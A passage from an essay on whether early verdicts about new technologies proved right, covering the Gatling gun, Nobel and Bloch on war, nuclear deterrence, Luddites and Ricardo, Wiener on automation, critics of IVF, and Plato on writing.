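If armies shrink as Gatling hoped, he is right by a wide margin. Even if every soldier in the small armies died, each side would lose 1,000 men instead of 15,000. But if armies stay at full size, the formula gives 500,000 battle deaths, five times the number of soldiers. Real soldiers would dig trenches long before that, but the trenches would have to stop 99 per cent of the fire just to bring deaths back to 15,000. Nothing in the gun's design makes armies shrink, and it saves lives only if they fall to about a sixth of their old size.

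Governments had a good reason not to shrink their armies. The size of army a country needs depends on its neighbour's, and the neighbour could buy Gatling guns too. During the Civil War Gatling offered the gun to anyone who would pay, including the Confederacy, and after the American army adopted it in 1866 he sold it to Britain, Austria, Russia and several South American governments. A country that cut its army a hundredfold while its neighbour did not would have faced a hundred gunners for each of its own. In the First World War the combatants mobilised more than 60 million men, and nearly ten million of them died.

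Small armies did become sufficient in places where only one side had the guns. American Heritage describes how 370 British troops with a few Gatlings held Alexandria in 1882 against thousands of rioters and Egyptian soldiers. The gun had made it cheaper to conquer people who had none, which was not what Gatling had promised. (The magazine also repeats a claim that machine guns caused 92 per cent of casualties in the First World War. That is far too high, because artillery caused more than half.)

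Gatling may not have had this hope when he designed the gun. He wrote the letter fifteen years after his patent, when he was selling the weapon around the world and had good reason to claim a humane motive. According to the American Society of Arms Collectors' *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (1991), his friend Benjamin Harrison, a colonel and later President, encouraged him to design weapons. The two accounts are compatible. His willingness to sell to any buyer fits either a humane or a commercial motive, since armies could shrink safely only if every side had the gun. If the letter was salesmanship, it was not a sincere verdict and so can't be an example of a mistaken one. If he meant it, he made an impact error, because he wanted fewer soldiers to die but was mistaken about what governments would do.

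### Nobel and Bloch on the end of war

Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, nearly went into business with Gatling. In an 1873 letter in the Indiana Historical Society's *Richard J. Gatling Collection*, Gatling calls Nobel's conditions for a contract with his company unacceptable. Nobel later moved further into arms, applying for a patent on a nearly smokeless powder in 1887 and buying the Bofors gun factory in 1894.

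In 1892 Alfred Nobel told his friend Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian novelist and peace campaigner, that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He imagined a day when two army corps could "annihilate each other within one second", and all civilised nations would recoil from war and dismiss their troops. Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother, includes the remark in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001). He finds no evidence for the popular theory that Alfred created the prize out of guilt.

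Nobel was right that weapons would become far more destructive. His conclusion also depended on the destruction being mutual, quick and certain, and on governments knowing this. The explosives of his day killed slowly enough for each side to hope it would win before it was ruined. He doesn't seem to have relied on terror alone to prevent war, though. He thought the most effective way was for countries to act together against any nation that broke the peace. In 1893 he warned von Suttner that Europe would relapse into barbarism if it had not reformed within thirty years.

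Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, made the most careful forecast of the three. He spent eight years on a six-volume study of modern war, with tables of rifle ranges, food supplies and government debts. He concluded that troops with modern rifles firing from cover would destroy any force that attacked them, so armies would have to dig in, and exhaustion would decide the war. His figures impressed reviewers. In 1899, one in The Spectator saw no reason to doubt that the rifle of the future would be forty times as effective as the French rifle of 1870. The literary scholar Charles Gannon later called Bloch's conclusion an "almost flawless prevision" of the Western Front.

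The English journalist W. T. Stead, who introduced Bloch's *Modern weapons and modern war* (1900), summed up its thesis as the claim that great war had become "a physical impossibility". His summary sounds absurd after 1914 and is a little unfair to Bloch, who expected armies to try a frontal attack under the new conditions and learn a lesson they would never forget. Bloch thought the strain would then end in famine, bankruptcy and the collapse of society. By "impossible" he meant that no country could win a war without losing more than it gained, and he was right about the empires of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary.

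Bloch was wrong about how much strain governments could bear. They borrowed, printed money, rationed food and brought women into the factories, and they kept the First World War going for more than four years. He also misjudged artillery. The American peace campaigner Edwin Mead wrote in his introduction to Bloch's *The Future of War in its Technical Economic and Political Relations* that Bloch thought it was rapidly becoming useless.

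Even if a long war would ruin everyone, as Bloch forecast, it does not follow that governments will avoid war. Many generals accepted that a long war would be ruinous and took this as a reason to attack first, with everything they had, and win quickly. A government that fully believed Bloch could still mobilise for fear that its neighbour did not believe him.

Bloch's verdict was less wrong than Gatling's because Bloch did not recommend the weapons as a cure. He called for international courts and thought spending on large armies was wasteful. Nobel did not live to see a weapon that met his conditions.

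### The reply from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons come close to meeting the conditions for Nobel's theory. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other within hours. Neither could hope to win by striking first, and both knew it. The great powers have not fought a full-scale war against one another in the 81 years since 1945, after fighting two in the previous 31. On this view, Nobel was right about how governments would respond to a sufficiently destructive weapon, but he was half a century early because he overestimated explosives.

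I think this argument defeats any general rule that deadlier weapons make war worse, but it supports only part of Nobel's prediction. The nuclear powers kept millions of troops rather than dismissing them, and fought through allies in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, when both had the bomb. Trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars may also have helped to keep the peace among the great powers.

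Deterrence also replaces frequent wars with a small chance of a much worse one. Suppose that without nuclear weapons a great-power war would break out every fifty years and kill 20 million people, an average of 400,000 a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion, deterrence saves lives on average only if nuclear war comes less than once in 2,500 years. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are too few to show that the risk is that low, because even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through all 81 without one would have been 44 per cent. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that the risk in some years was well above zero. Nobel could therefore be right about how governments respond while the verdict on the weapon is still wrong.

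### Machine-breakers and an economist who changed his mind

Gatling hoped that his gun would reduce the need for soldiers by letting one man do the job of many. Workers expected labour-saving machines to have a similar effect, and feared them because their own jobs were at risk.

In 1811 stocking knitters around Nottingham began to smash knitting frames in the name of a probably mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Woollen-cloth finishers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire soon joined in. The Luddites objected to employers who used machines to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained labour, rather than to machines themselves. The knitters had worked on frames all their lives. The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offence. Many of these men predicted quite accurately what would happen to their own trades, though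 "Luddite" has since come to mean someone too ignorant to see the benefits of technology.

The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefits every class once workers have moved to new jobs. He withdrew that opinion in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that the workers' belief that machines often harm them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

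In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on workers, who produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessaries, giving him £2,000 profit. One year he puts half of them to work building a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessaries. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 to support workers the next year instead of £13,000. If the machine goes on earning him £2,000 a year, he is no worse off, but the workers whom the £7,500 difference would have supported lose their jobs.

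Ricardo did not think this outcome was inevitable. He argued that employers usually introduce machines gradually and pay for them out of new savings, and that cheaper goods let them save more and hire again. He also opposed discouraging machinery, since capital would go abroad and take the jobs with it. He had found an effect he had previously missed, and so had withdrawn his claim that nobody loses.

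### Displacement and new tasks

Economists now usually separate three effects of a labour-saving machine. It takes over tasks that people used to do (displacement), which by itself lowers the demand for workers. It also makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more of them or spend the savings on something else. Finally, people invent new tasks, such as repairing the machine or selling what it makes. Employment falls if displacement outweighs the other two effects.

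The number of jobs in a trade equals its output multiplied by the labour needed for each unit. The economist James Bessen found that in American cotton weaving, machines removed about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. Output therefore had to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers employed. Demand grew by more than that because many people had owned only one set of clothes and wanted more, so the number of weaving jobs rose. Once people had enough clothes, further automation reduced the number of jobs.

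When demand for one product runs out, workers have to move to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a toy example in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour make ten of each. A machine then halves the labour needed for a hot dog. If people still want only ten hot dogs in buns, a third of the labour is idle. If they want fifteen, the same 30 units can make them, and nobody needs to be out of work.

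For this to happen, five units of labour have to move from hot dogs to buns. The example assumes that a sausage-maker can bake, lives near a bakery and can wait until it hires, and that no machine makes buns for less than the sausage-maker needs to live on. Each assumption has often held over a century but not over a decade.

New tasks have employed a great many people in the long run. David Autor and other economists estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in categories that did not exist in 1940. People also took some of the gain from machinery as free time. In a 1933 essay, excerpted in MIT Technology Review as *The End of Drudgery* (Jackson, 2015), the engineer Dugald Jackson pointed out that the early factory week of 84 or even 90 hours had fallen to between 40 and 48. Jackson was defending machinery during the Depression, and machinery did help shorten the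 week, but unions and factory laws contributed as much as engineers did.

### The weavers and their grandchildren

Labour-saving machines first created work for the hand-loom weavers of Lancashire, then took it away. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, so employers needed far more people to weave it. The number of hand-loom weavers in the British cotton trade roughly tripled between the 1790s and the 1820s, to about 240,000. As the power loom took over their work, the number fell to around 43,000 by 1850 and about 3,000 in the early 1860s.

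A hand-loom weaver in Bolton earned about 33 shillings a week in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and five and a half shillings around 1830. Food prices also fell after 1815, so real pay fell by less than five-sixths, but the loss was still catastrophic. The power loom caused only part of it. By 1813, when Britain had just 2,400 power looms, pay had already fallen a long way, mostly because so many newcomers had entered an easily learned trade. By 1833 there were about 100,000, and those certainly kept pay from recovering. Parliament could have reduced the harm, but it had rejected a minimum wage for the weavers in 1808.

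British workers as a whole fared differently, and how they fared depends on the period. The economic historian Robert Allen compiled these figures for output and wages.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| Whole period | +177% | +150% |

Real wages rose to two and a half times their earlier level over the whole period, but they grew by only 0.2 per cent a year in the first sixty years, when most of the gains went to the owners of capital. A weaver who was twenty in 1795 was sixty-five by the time wages began to rise quickly. Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, use different price data and find faster growth in the early decades, but nobody has found a wage series in which hand-loom weavers did well.

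The 12 per cent rise may also understate what industry did for the average worker. England's population doubled between 1780 and 1840, and in earlier centuries growth like that had pushed wages down, so without the machines the average worker might have become poorer. The weaver, however, would have gone on weaving at the old rate.

A Luddite weaver who said that the machines would ruin his trade was right, and so was an economist who said that they would enrich the weaver's great-grandchildren. The economist was wrong, though, if he told the weaver that he would benefit himself. The two disagree about the overall verdict because they count different people. Someone who counts everyone equally up to 1900 will find the gains much larger than the losses, since millions of people had more to eat and wear for decades. Someone who thinks that a gain to strangers cannot justify ruining a family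 that never agreed to it will reject that calculation, and better wage data won't settle the disagreement.

### Was Wiener naive?

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener expected the same thing to happen to the human brain. He was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, that an industrial company had asked for his advice on control systems (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949). He knew he would recommend a small, fast computer connected to instruments that measure what a machine is doing and to motors that correct it. He wrote that this would lead to "the factory without employees".

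Wiener turned the company down and offered to help the union either own such machines for the benefit of workers or suppress them. He thought that under the existing industrial system the unemployment "can only be disastrous", and guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if there was a war. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he added that the depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke" by comparison. He reasoned that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions.

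In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, part of the 2013 MIRI project, Jonah Sinick (2013) judged Wiener's prediction of mass unemployment naive. He granted that more than a million American factory workers had lost their jobs to automation from the 1960s on. But unemployment was around 6 per cent when Wiener wrote and around 7 per cent in later decades, far below the level of the Depression. Sinick thought that Wiener had relied on one strong-looking argument and ignored the ways in which markets adjust. The journalist Ronald Bailey also wrote, in *Were the Luddites right?*, that the mass unemployment did not occur.

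Sinick's readers raised several objections. One pointed out that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5 to 70 per cent since 1950. Sinick replied that more men were now students or pensioners, and that many had wives who earned. Another reader argued that events had not tested Wiener's prediction, because Wiener had said that the average person would have nothing to sell once machines could do the brain's routine work, and in 2013 machines still could not do most of it. If a machine can do everything that a person of average ability can do, for less than that person needs to live on, market adjustment doesn't help. A third reader noted that horses had also been productive workers until engines replaced them, and that they found no new tasks.

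The reader who thought the prediction untested could not find a specific time scale in Wiener's writings, but his letter to Reuther gives one. Twenty years from 1949 is 1969, when American unemployment was 3.5 per cent, but the car factory without employees had not arrived by then either. Because Wiener was wrong about when the machines would come, the missed date is weak evidence on whether he was also wrong about markets.

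Wiener's own writing contradicts Sinick's other charge, that Wiener hardly changed his mind as evidence came in. Muehlhauser and Sinick show that the charge rested on somebody else's summary of Wiener's views, and Sinick later said he could not remember his grounds for it. In the 1954 edition Wiener said he was less pessimistic than in 1950, because he had met managers who took the danger seriously. He also expected farms and corner shops to escape the worst effects, and admitted that he was no expert on the economics. In the 1960s he changed his view again and wrote, prematurely, that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

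"Naive" is fair as a description of Wiener's economics in 1949. He moved directly from machines that replace factory workers to a general depression, and said almost nothing about what people would buy with the savings or what else the workers might do. He was less naive about politics. His verdict was conditional on who owned the machines, and in the same book he allowed that they might one day give people the leisure for a full cultural life. (Forecasts of great benefit from AI depend on a similar condition.)

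The conditions Wiener described have only recently begun to exist, now that AI can do much of the routine work in an office. Nobody yet knows whether the people who did that work will be left without any, as the horses were, or find new tasks, as the weavers' grandchildren did.

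## Were the early critics of writing and IVF right about the effects but wrong about the harm?

The dispute over machinery was about jobs and wages, which both sides valued. Critics of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), by contrast, predicted paid surrogacy, large stores of frozen embryos and parents choosing among embryos, and took for granted that these would be bad. All three now exist, and most people approve of IVF, which made them possible.

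In IVF, a doctor gives a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, collects the eggs, fertilises them in a dish and puts an embryo into her womb a few days later. The British physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe developed it for women with blocked fallopian tubes. Nearly all the predictions follow from the embryo spending those few days outside anyone's body, where somebody can examine it, freeze it, experiment on it, throw it away or give it to another woman.

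### What Watson and Kass expected

*Pandora's Baby* (Henig, 2003) describes how James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, warned Congress about human cloning in January 1971, wrote about it in the Atlantic in May, and in July accused Edwards of a form of "infanticide". In the Atlantic article, Watson predicted that handling human eggs in the laboratory would become general medical practice in many countries "within some ten to twenty years", and that people would then try to clone humans. It is less clear that he thought this would be bad. Henig reads the article as an appeal to start discussing the matter. He sounded gloomier by 1974, when, according to *From “Frankenstein” to Families*, he told the New York Times that "All hell will break loose, politically and morally, all over the world."

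Leon Kass, an American physician and biochemist who had turned to ethics, gave a clearer verdict in *Making Babies* (1972), an essay in The Public Interest. It opens with a warning that the technological conquest of nature would soon be turned on man himself. Kass (1979) later wrote that the essay had concluded it would be foolish to acquire and use the new powers over reproduction.

Much of the early alarm came from experts. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), which Kass himself advised on, found that the loudest critics were biomedical researchers, philosophers and ethicists, and that the public had not yet reacted in a concerted way. Some journalists were alarmed too. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the British magazine Nova suggested in 1972 that test-tube babies were "the biggest threat since the atom bomb". Britain's Medical Research Council had refused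 to fund Edwards and Steptoe in 1971, partly on ethical grounds and partly because nobody had tried the technique on other primates first.

The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978. Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* reported that summer that a 1975 order barred the American health department from paying for IVF experiments unless a national ethics board approved them, and that the government had taken until 1978 to appoint the board. Kass made his most specific forecasts in a long paper for the board, printed in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). He predicted that egg donation, embryo donation and surrogacy would be possible immediately, that scientists would grow embryos past the blastocyst stage (a ball of about a hundred cells, five days old) and alter their genes, and that embryo banks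 would open, perhaps as businesses.

### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use within 10 to 20 years (Watson) | More than 13 million births worldwide; 2.6% of American births and 3.1% of British births in 2023 | Fulfilled on time |
| Surrogacy (Kass) | American IVF cycles using a surrogate rose from 727 in 1999 to 3,432 in 2013, and have risen since; several European countries ban the practice | Fulfilled where legal |
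| Trade in eggs, sperm and embryos (Kass) | American egg donors commonly receive several thousand dollars; Britain caps their compensation at £985 | Fulfilled in the United States |
| Banks of frozen embryos (Kass) | About 400,000 in American clinics in 2002, and probably over a million now | Fulfilled |
| Research on older embryos (Kass) | Two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days in 2016 | Fulfilled, up to a 14-day limit |
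| Embryo selection (Kass, in later writing) | Around half of American IVF cycles now include genetic tests of embryos | Fulfilled, but "designer babies" is disputed |
| Genetic alteration of embryos (Kass) | Common in research; three known children, all from one Chinese experiment, whose leader went to prison | Fulfilled in the laboratory |
| Attempts at human cloning (Watson) | A few groups announced attempts, but nobody has shown a cloned child | No known births |
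| Harm to the children (both) | Somewhat more premature births and birth defects | Disputed, and small for most children |
| Damage to families (Kass) | Children do about as well as others, but many want to know their donors | Disputed |
| Worldwide moral and political uproar (Watson) | Fierce disputes over embryos in some countries, and general acceptance of IVF | Mostly unfulfilled |

Watson was right about IVF but wrong to expect cloning to follow soon after. IVF gives scientists access to the egg. To clone an adult, they must also get the nucleus of an adult cell to behave like that of a new embryo, which proved much harder. The Scottish team that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 started with 277 eggs and got one lamb. Cohen and George (2016) note that many critics in the 1970s treated IVF and cloning as equally imminent, and they also criticize scientists who made the opposite mistake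 of assuring the public that human cloning was impossible.

Kass overestimated some effects of IVF and underestimated others. He thought the demand for donated embryos and surrogates was probably greater than the demand from couples using their own eggs and sperm, but most patients still use their own. He foresaw embryo banks but not how many embryos they would hold, because he saw a good chance that doctors could avoid surplus embryos by freezing the eggs, then thawing and fertilising one a month. Embryos survived freezing well by the mid-1980s, but eggs did not until the 2000s, so clinics fertilised all the eggs at once and stored the embryos they didn't use.

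The evidence on children's health is mostly reassuring. In a 2012 study of about 300,000 births in South Australia, Michael Davies and colleagues found birth defects in 8.3 per cent of children born after assisted conception and 5.8 per cent of other children. Part of the gap arose because the parents who used assisted conception were older and had more medical problems. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found no clear excess of birth defects after ordinary IVF, but still found one when a single sperm had been injected into the egg.

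Twins and triplets were a much bigger problem. For decades clinics transferred two or more embryos at a time to improve the odds of a pregnancy, and many of the babies were born early and small. Kass had no particular reason to expect this, since he understood that the British doctors transferred only one embryo. Most clinics have now gone back to transferring one.

The psychologist Susan Golombok and colleagues followed 65 British families who had used surrogacy, donated eggs or donated sperm, and compared them with 52 who had conceived without help. When the children were 20, the two groups did not differ in the young people's psychological health or in how well they got on with their mothers. The study is small, but it doesn't support the idea that such families break down. It does fit Kass's claim that clarity about one's origins is crucial to a sense of identity, because Golombok found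 better relationships in families that told the children early about their origins. Many other donor-conceived adults have searched for their donors, and since 2005 Britain has required new donors to be identifiable once the child turns 18.

*The Genetic Genie*, in The Wilson Quarterly, quotes Kass's later warning that the road from IVF "leads all the way to the world of designer babies". Companies now rank embryos by genetic risk of disease, and a few rank them by predicted height or intelligence. But parents can choose only among the embryos they have. A group led by the geneticist Shai Carmi calculated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. More accurate scores would raise that figure, but selecting an embryo this way is still far from designing a child.

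### What Kass took back

By 1979 Kass had changed his mind about much, but he told the Ethics Advisory Board that his view was still negative, "though less intensely so", and that he could not decide whether he had grown wiser or more callous. In a footnote, he mentioned that a colleague had teased him that his milder tone showed how people get used to their "technological nightmares".

Kass changed his mind most about risk. In the early 1970s he had wanted doctors to wait until they could rule out harm to the child, who could not consent to the experiment. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz, writing for the same board, objected that this rule would end medical research, because research is needed only where people are ignorant, and acting in ignorance is risky. By then Kass had dropped the rule and asked only that IVF be about as safe as ordinary conception. He argued that a stricter standard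 would be unfair to infertile couples, since known carriers of genetic disease were free to have children. He added that a couple's eagerness for a child might make up for a slightly higher risk.

He also had no objection in principle to a married couple using IVF with their own eggs and sperm. Some embryos would die, but he pointed out that more than half of naturally fertilised eggs fail too. He opposed a ban, writing that "Not every folly can or should be legislated against," but asked that the government not pay. His 1979 view of the most common use of IVF was therefore already close to the usual view today.

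Kass still objected to surrogacy, to most experiments on embryos and to what might come next. Some people accepted unpaid surrogacy but not paid surrogacy because they feared that poor women would be exploited. Kass replied that if there were nothing wrong with carrying another woman's child, there would be nothing wrong with earning a living by it, so these people must already feel that surrogacy degrades the woman who does it. This doesn't quite follow. Most countries let people donate a kidney but not sell one, and hardly anyone there thinks that donating degrades the donor. People there object to the sale because they worry about what a desperate person would agree to.

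His argument about the future is better than its reputation. He said it was mainly about justification and only secondarily a prediction. If the board approved IVF because it gives a married couple a child of their own, that reason would justify only that use. If it approved IVF as a treatment for infertility, the same reason would also justify surrogates, donated eggs and even an artificial womb. Public policy in many places adopted the broader reason, and much of what he listed followed.

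Kass thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a defensible stage of development at which to stop embryo research. Britain found one in 1990, when Parliament set the limit at 14 days, roughly when the first trace of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit has lasted more than three decades, and many other countries have adopted it, although Britain's regulator now wants to extend it to 28 days.

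### Mistaken fears or comfortable people?

Public opinion of IVF moved quickly. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that making babies this way was against God's will. In August 1978, a month after Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found about 60 per cent in favour of making IVF available and a little over a quarter against. In 2024, 82 per cent told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable, and 10 per cent called it wrong. The pollsters asked different questions, so the figures do not form a proper trend, but support clearly grew. The columnist Ellen Goodman had predicted this in January 1980, writing that to some people IVF was a small step that we would soon accept, as we had accepted "the once-diabolical diaphragm" (quoted in First Things' *Ellen Goodman’s 1980 IVF Predictions*).

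The usual view is that the fears were mistaken. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), says that the country moved on from Kass's objections as soon as IVF worked, and that most people now find it an "ethical no-brainer". He thinks that people in every age predict dystopias that never arrive. In a free society, he argues, people try a new thing, weigh its benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and deal with specific harms as they appear. That fairly describes what happened with IVF twins.

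Pinker also insists that delaying a technology harms people. IVF had produced about 6.5 million children by 2016, and about twice as many by now. If it had arrived ten years later and spread at the same pace, roughly half of today's IVF children would not exist, and their parents would have waited longer for a child or never had one. Kass acknowledged the suffering of infertile couples but described research on IVF as "so little important to the national health".

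Pinker is less convincing about the dystopias, since paid surrogacy and frozen embryos were on Kass's list and both came about. In 2012, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat replied to a journalist who had cited IVF as proof that moral panics pass. In the passage that the literary scholar Alan Jacobs reprints on his blog, ayjay, Douthat argues that Watson was right about the consequences and wrong only about how society would respond. He says the slippery slope was real, and "going down it just turned out to be a relatively comfortable experience". Jacobs adds that societies often reweigh harms and benefits in this way, sometimes wisely and sometimes not.

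Douthat goes further in a passage quoted in First Things' *Sometimes You Ought to Panic When You're Sliding Down the Slippery Slope*. He suggests that a "naive" culture, one that has not yet experienced the benefits of an innovation, may see its costs more clearly. The suggestion has some merit, because people who owe their children to IVF have a strong reason not to think badly of it. But a naive culture is also badly placed to judge the benefits, since nobody in 1972 had met an IVF child.

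Wide approval of IVF has not made people comfortable with most of the practices further down the slippery slope. In the 2024 Gallup poll that found this approval, only 49 per cent thought it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos, and 43 per cent thought it wrong. About one American in ten accepts human cloning. France, Germany and Italy all allow IVF but forbid surrogacy. This suggests that people are distinguishing between practices rather than growing numb to them, though it doesn't show that they have drawn the distinctions correctly. Whether later acceptance can prove a critic wrong is a separate question.

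Douthat blames the American market in eggs and surrogacy on a lack of regulation, to which Kass's own advice may have contributed. Supporters of federal funding had argued that it would bring regulation. Kass answered that medical ethics and the fear of lawsuits would be enough. The board found the research acceptable anyway, but the government never funded it, and American IVF developed in private clinics. Britain licensed its clinics and bars agencies from arranging surrogacy for profit, though it has been more permissive about research. The British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years* quotes an account of how the regulator approved stem cells from spare embryos, embryos made by cloning techniques and several other practices "one by one", without the uproar seen in Germany and the United States.

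Watson's mistakes were mainly factual. He expected cloning too soon and an uproar that mostly did not come. His values also changed later. Henig reports that by 2002 he was defending genetic enhancement and asking, "Who wants an ugly baby?"

Kass also made factual mistakes, about demand and probably about families, but they don't explain most of what remained of his verdict. He thought that selling eggs or renting a womb treats the body as mere stuff, and that this is bad even if everyone involved is healthy and content, so studies of children's health don't bear on his objection. Unlike Arrhenius, he lived to see the effects. In 2003, as head of President George W. Bush's bioethics council, he was still warning about the dignity of procreation in much the same words. His admirers value him for asking such questions at all. The New Atlantis' *Bioethics and The Public Interest* presents him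 as the writer who asked how wisdom could keep up with biological knowledge. By his own values, Kass was not clearly wrong about surrogacy or embryo research. He largely foresaw their effects and gave them more weight than most of his successors did.

### The king who disliked writing

Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, contains a criticism of writing that is often cited as an example of foolish resistance to new technology. In it, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that writing will weaken people's memories, because they will rely on marks outside themselves instead of exercising their memories. He adds that they will read a great deal without being taught, and so will have "the show of wisdom without the reality", in Benjamin Jowett's translation. Socrates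 himself also complains that readers cannot question a written text or get a different explanation when they misunderstand it.

Plato wrote the story about four centuries after the Greeks began using their alphabet, so he was describing something he could see around him, not really making an early forecast. It is unclear whether he shared King Thamus's verdict, since he wrote the dialogue down and his Socrates allows that notes are useful against the forgetfulness of old age. But Thamus makes two definite claims about writing's effects, and psychologists have tested modern versions of both.

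The experiment closest to the king's claim about memory is by Michelle Eskritt and Sierra Ma (2014). They had people prepare for a card game in which players must remember where each card lies. Half studied the cards, and the other half took notes on paper, which the experimenters then took away without warning. Both groups remembered equally well which cards there were, but the note-takers remembered fewer of the positions. They seem to have forgotten what they expected to be able to look up.

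Computers can have a similar effect. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) asked people to type trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the entries remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. Another experiment in the same paper suggested that hard questions make people think of computers, but a large replication project failed to reproduce that result in 2018. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) did replicate the finding that people remember saved information less well, but only when people had reason to trust the computer to keep it.

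The forgetting is also useful. In Storm and Stone (2015), people who studied two files in turn remembered the second better if they had been able to save the first, presumably because they no longer had to keep its contents in mind.

The king's second claim also has some support. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) found that people who had just looked up explanations on the internet rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects they had not looked up. They had apparently mistaken access to knowledge for knowledge. These experiments measured how people rated themselves after using a search engine, so they are only indirect evidence about scrolls. Still, Thamus did better than the critics of several later media, who predicted effects that researchers looked for and did not find.

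He overestimated how much writing would weaken memory. People forget particular things they have recorded, but there is little sign that literacy weakens memory in general. In the 1970s Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script, which many learn outside school. Those who could read it did about as well on most memory tests as those who could not read at all. Men who had learned to recite the Qur'an, a written text that gave them more practice at memorising, were better than others at recalling a growing list in order.

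The king also used the wrong baseline when he compared readers with people who carry their knowledge faithfully in their heads, because such people seem to be rarer than he supposed. When Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia, many of whom could not read, the singers said they repeated a song word for word, but the recordings differed from one performance to the next. The psychologist Ian Hunter concluded in 1985 that nobody had reliably documented word-for-word recall of more than about fifty words in a society without writing. The Vedic hymns of India are the usual counterexample, though scholars disagree about whether early reciters had written texts to check against. To recall long passages exactly, people usually need a text to learn from and to correct their mistakes.

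Few readers now think writing does more harm than good, because the harm is small and the benefits are huge. A person who writes down a debt or a proof may forget the details but can look them up, and so can a stranger two thousand years later. Thamus's mistake was therefore mostly factual. He noticed a real effect, but he exaggerated it and left out nearly all the benefits.

However, part of the disagreement is about how much different kinds of knowledge matter. Plato's Socrates thought that the knowledge most worth having is the kind a person can defend under questioning, and that owning a book adds nothing to it. Someone who agrees can accept all these findings and still want schools to make pupils learn more by heart and explain it aloud.

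## By whose values is an early verdict judged wrong?

Kass opposed IVF, which 82 per cent of Americans approved of in a 2024 Gallup poll. He could deny that this approval proves him wrong, because he had feared that people would get used to things they ought to resist. On his view, the poll shows how used to IVF they have become.

Whether an early verdict was wrong depends on the standard we use. We could judge it by what the analyst would have concluded from their own values if they had known all the effects. We could judge it by the values of the people who later live with the technology. Or we could use a standard that doesn't depend on what either of them wants, such as a list of things that are good for any human being.

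### Warming and IVF by each standard

Arrhenius's 1908 verdict on warming fails by all three. He would probably have withdrawn it himself if he had known the full effects, and most people today think warming harmful. Independent standards also condemn it. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge societies by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes good health and adequate shelter, which failed harvests and flooded towns take away. The Catholic Church starts from a very different account of what is good for people, but Pope Francis condemned much the same harms in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*.

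The verdict on IVF depends on the standard used. Kass's objections to surrogacy and embryo research still hold by his own values, since he largely foresaw the effects. He was wrong about IVF itself by the values of later Americans, but they are almost evenly divided on destroying embryos. The independent standards also conflict. Nussbaum's list includes choice in matters of reproduction, which counts in favour of IVF. The Vatican rejected IVF in 1987, even for a married couple using their own eggs and sperm, partly because it separates conception from sex.

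The answer differs between the two cases because warming threatens food and homes, which people need whatever else they want. Much of the dispute about IVF is over what an embryo is and how people should treat their bodies, and people have no comparable common ground on those questions.

Each standard also has a weakness. If we use the analyst's own values, cruel analysts make no mistake as long as they get the cruelty they wanted. If we use later opinion, we have to say how much later. A reader in the 1950s who looked forward to the "boom in the north" would have thought Arrhenius right, and a reader in 2001 would have thought him wrong. An independent standard avoids both problems, but people who disagree about IVF tend to disagree about which standard is correct.

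### Perversions and rituals

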